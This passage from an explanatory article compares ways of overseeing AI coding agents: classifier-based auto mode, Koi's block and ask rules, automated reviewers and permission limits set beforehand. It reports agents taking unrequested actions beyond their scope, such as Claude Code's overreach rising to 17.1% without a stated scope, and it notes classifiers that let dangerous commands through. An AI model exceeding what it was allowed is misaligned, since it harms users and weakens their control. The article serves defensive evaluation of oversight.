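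The average can also mislead because errors may cluster. If each of the 200 actions had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, 45% of sessions would have no false blocks, and only about one in 80,000 would have three in a row. But Anthropic's documentation says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems of the company using it. Anthropic's *auto mode config* gives the example of a team's cloud storage, which the classifier treats as untrusted until someone adds it to the settings.

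If 100 people each run one session of 200 actions, the same average gives 80 false blocks. Four people who work with that cloud storage could get 20 each, and the other 96 none. A company should therefore count blocks by session and team, and look first at the people who have the most.

### The effect on completed work

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The figure is consistent with a real benefit but doesn't establish one, because people who adopt auto mode may already be heavier users of agents, and the number of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

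Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either claim, because it doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones or measure how long the tasks took.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which works inside a sandbox while a separate agent reviews its requests to go beyond it. OpenAI says that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Neither figure measures how many refusals were wrong.

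### Koi's block and ask modes

Koi, a product that the security company Palo Alto Networks acquired, lets a customer's administrators write the rules for agents' commands, file access, outside tools and network requests. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) describes two settings for agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. "Block" refuses an action, and "ask" pauses the agent until the user approves. When a rule stops an action, a message in the agent's chat window explains why, and the developer can request an exception there.

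An administrator could, for example, block all uploads to unfamiliar storage services, but this would also stop an honest handover. Prompting the user instead would let a thief continue. Purview's settings involve the same tradeoff. Koi's ask setting is meant to confirm the user's intent, but a tired developer can approve its prompts as automatically as any others.

If administrators grant most requests for exceptions to a rule, that rule probably blocks too much legitimate work. Counting these requests would still miss developers who gave up or found another way to do the job.

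Palo Alto Networks says that these controls don't compromise productivity, but its announcement doesn't include a false-positive rate, waiting times for exceptions or any measured effect on completed work. Anthropic's evidence has weaknesses, but it does include an estimate that customers can check.

### People, classifiers and limits set beforehand

The best reason to ask a person is that they may know something the agent's records don't contain, such as a manager's approval of the handover. Anthropic recommends human review for important changes to live systems. It also describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, but few people can do that 200 times a day.

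A classifier isn't subject to fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so a routine approval prompt after the classifier would have caught about 5% of what it missed. But a weakness in a classifier affects every employee who relies on it, whereas mistakes vary from person to person.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode than the experiment, because users choose their mode and the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

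Limiting an agent's permissions beforehand avoids some of these judgements. An agent that can't open the customer database can't leak it, however badly it misunderstands a request. But somebody has to maintain the limits. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the health technology company Garner Health describes how tedious it is to keep lists of approved commands by hand. Some rules also don't fit the available controls. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) gives the example of "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains, while permission rules are based on commands and locations.

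Written instructions can help, but agents may still exceed them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested how often agents take unrequested actions on harmless tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), which reviews the results, removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%. Users rarely write such a statement, so ordinary requests may be closer to the condition without one.

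People also hesitate to set firm limits. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, one had help from an automated reviewer, and one set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

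| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the person | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set beforehand | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The rules did worst because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since the actions included calling the airport to confirm a flight. The study is weaker evidence about limits that a company's administrators set, because employees can't change those to "ask me".

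A company could set fixed limits that block an agent from data it never needs, review routine work automatically, and require a person's approval for the few irreversible actions. If a sales employee needs files on three customers, limiting the agent to those files protects the other customers' data even if nobody notices a problem in an approval prompt.
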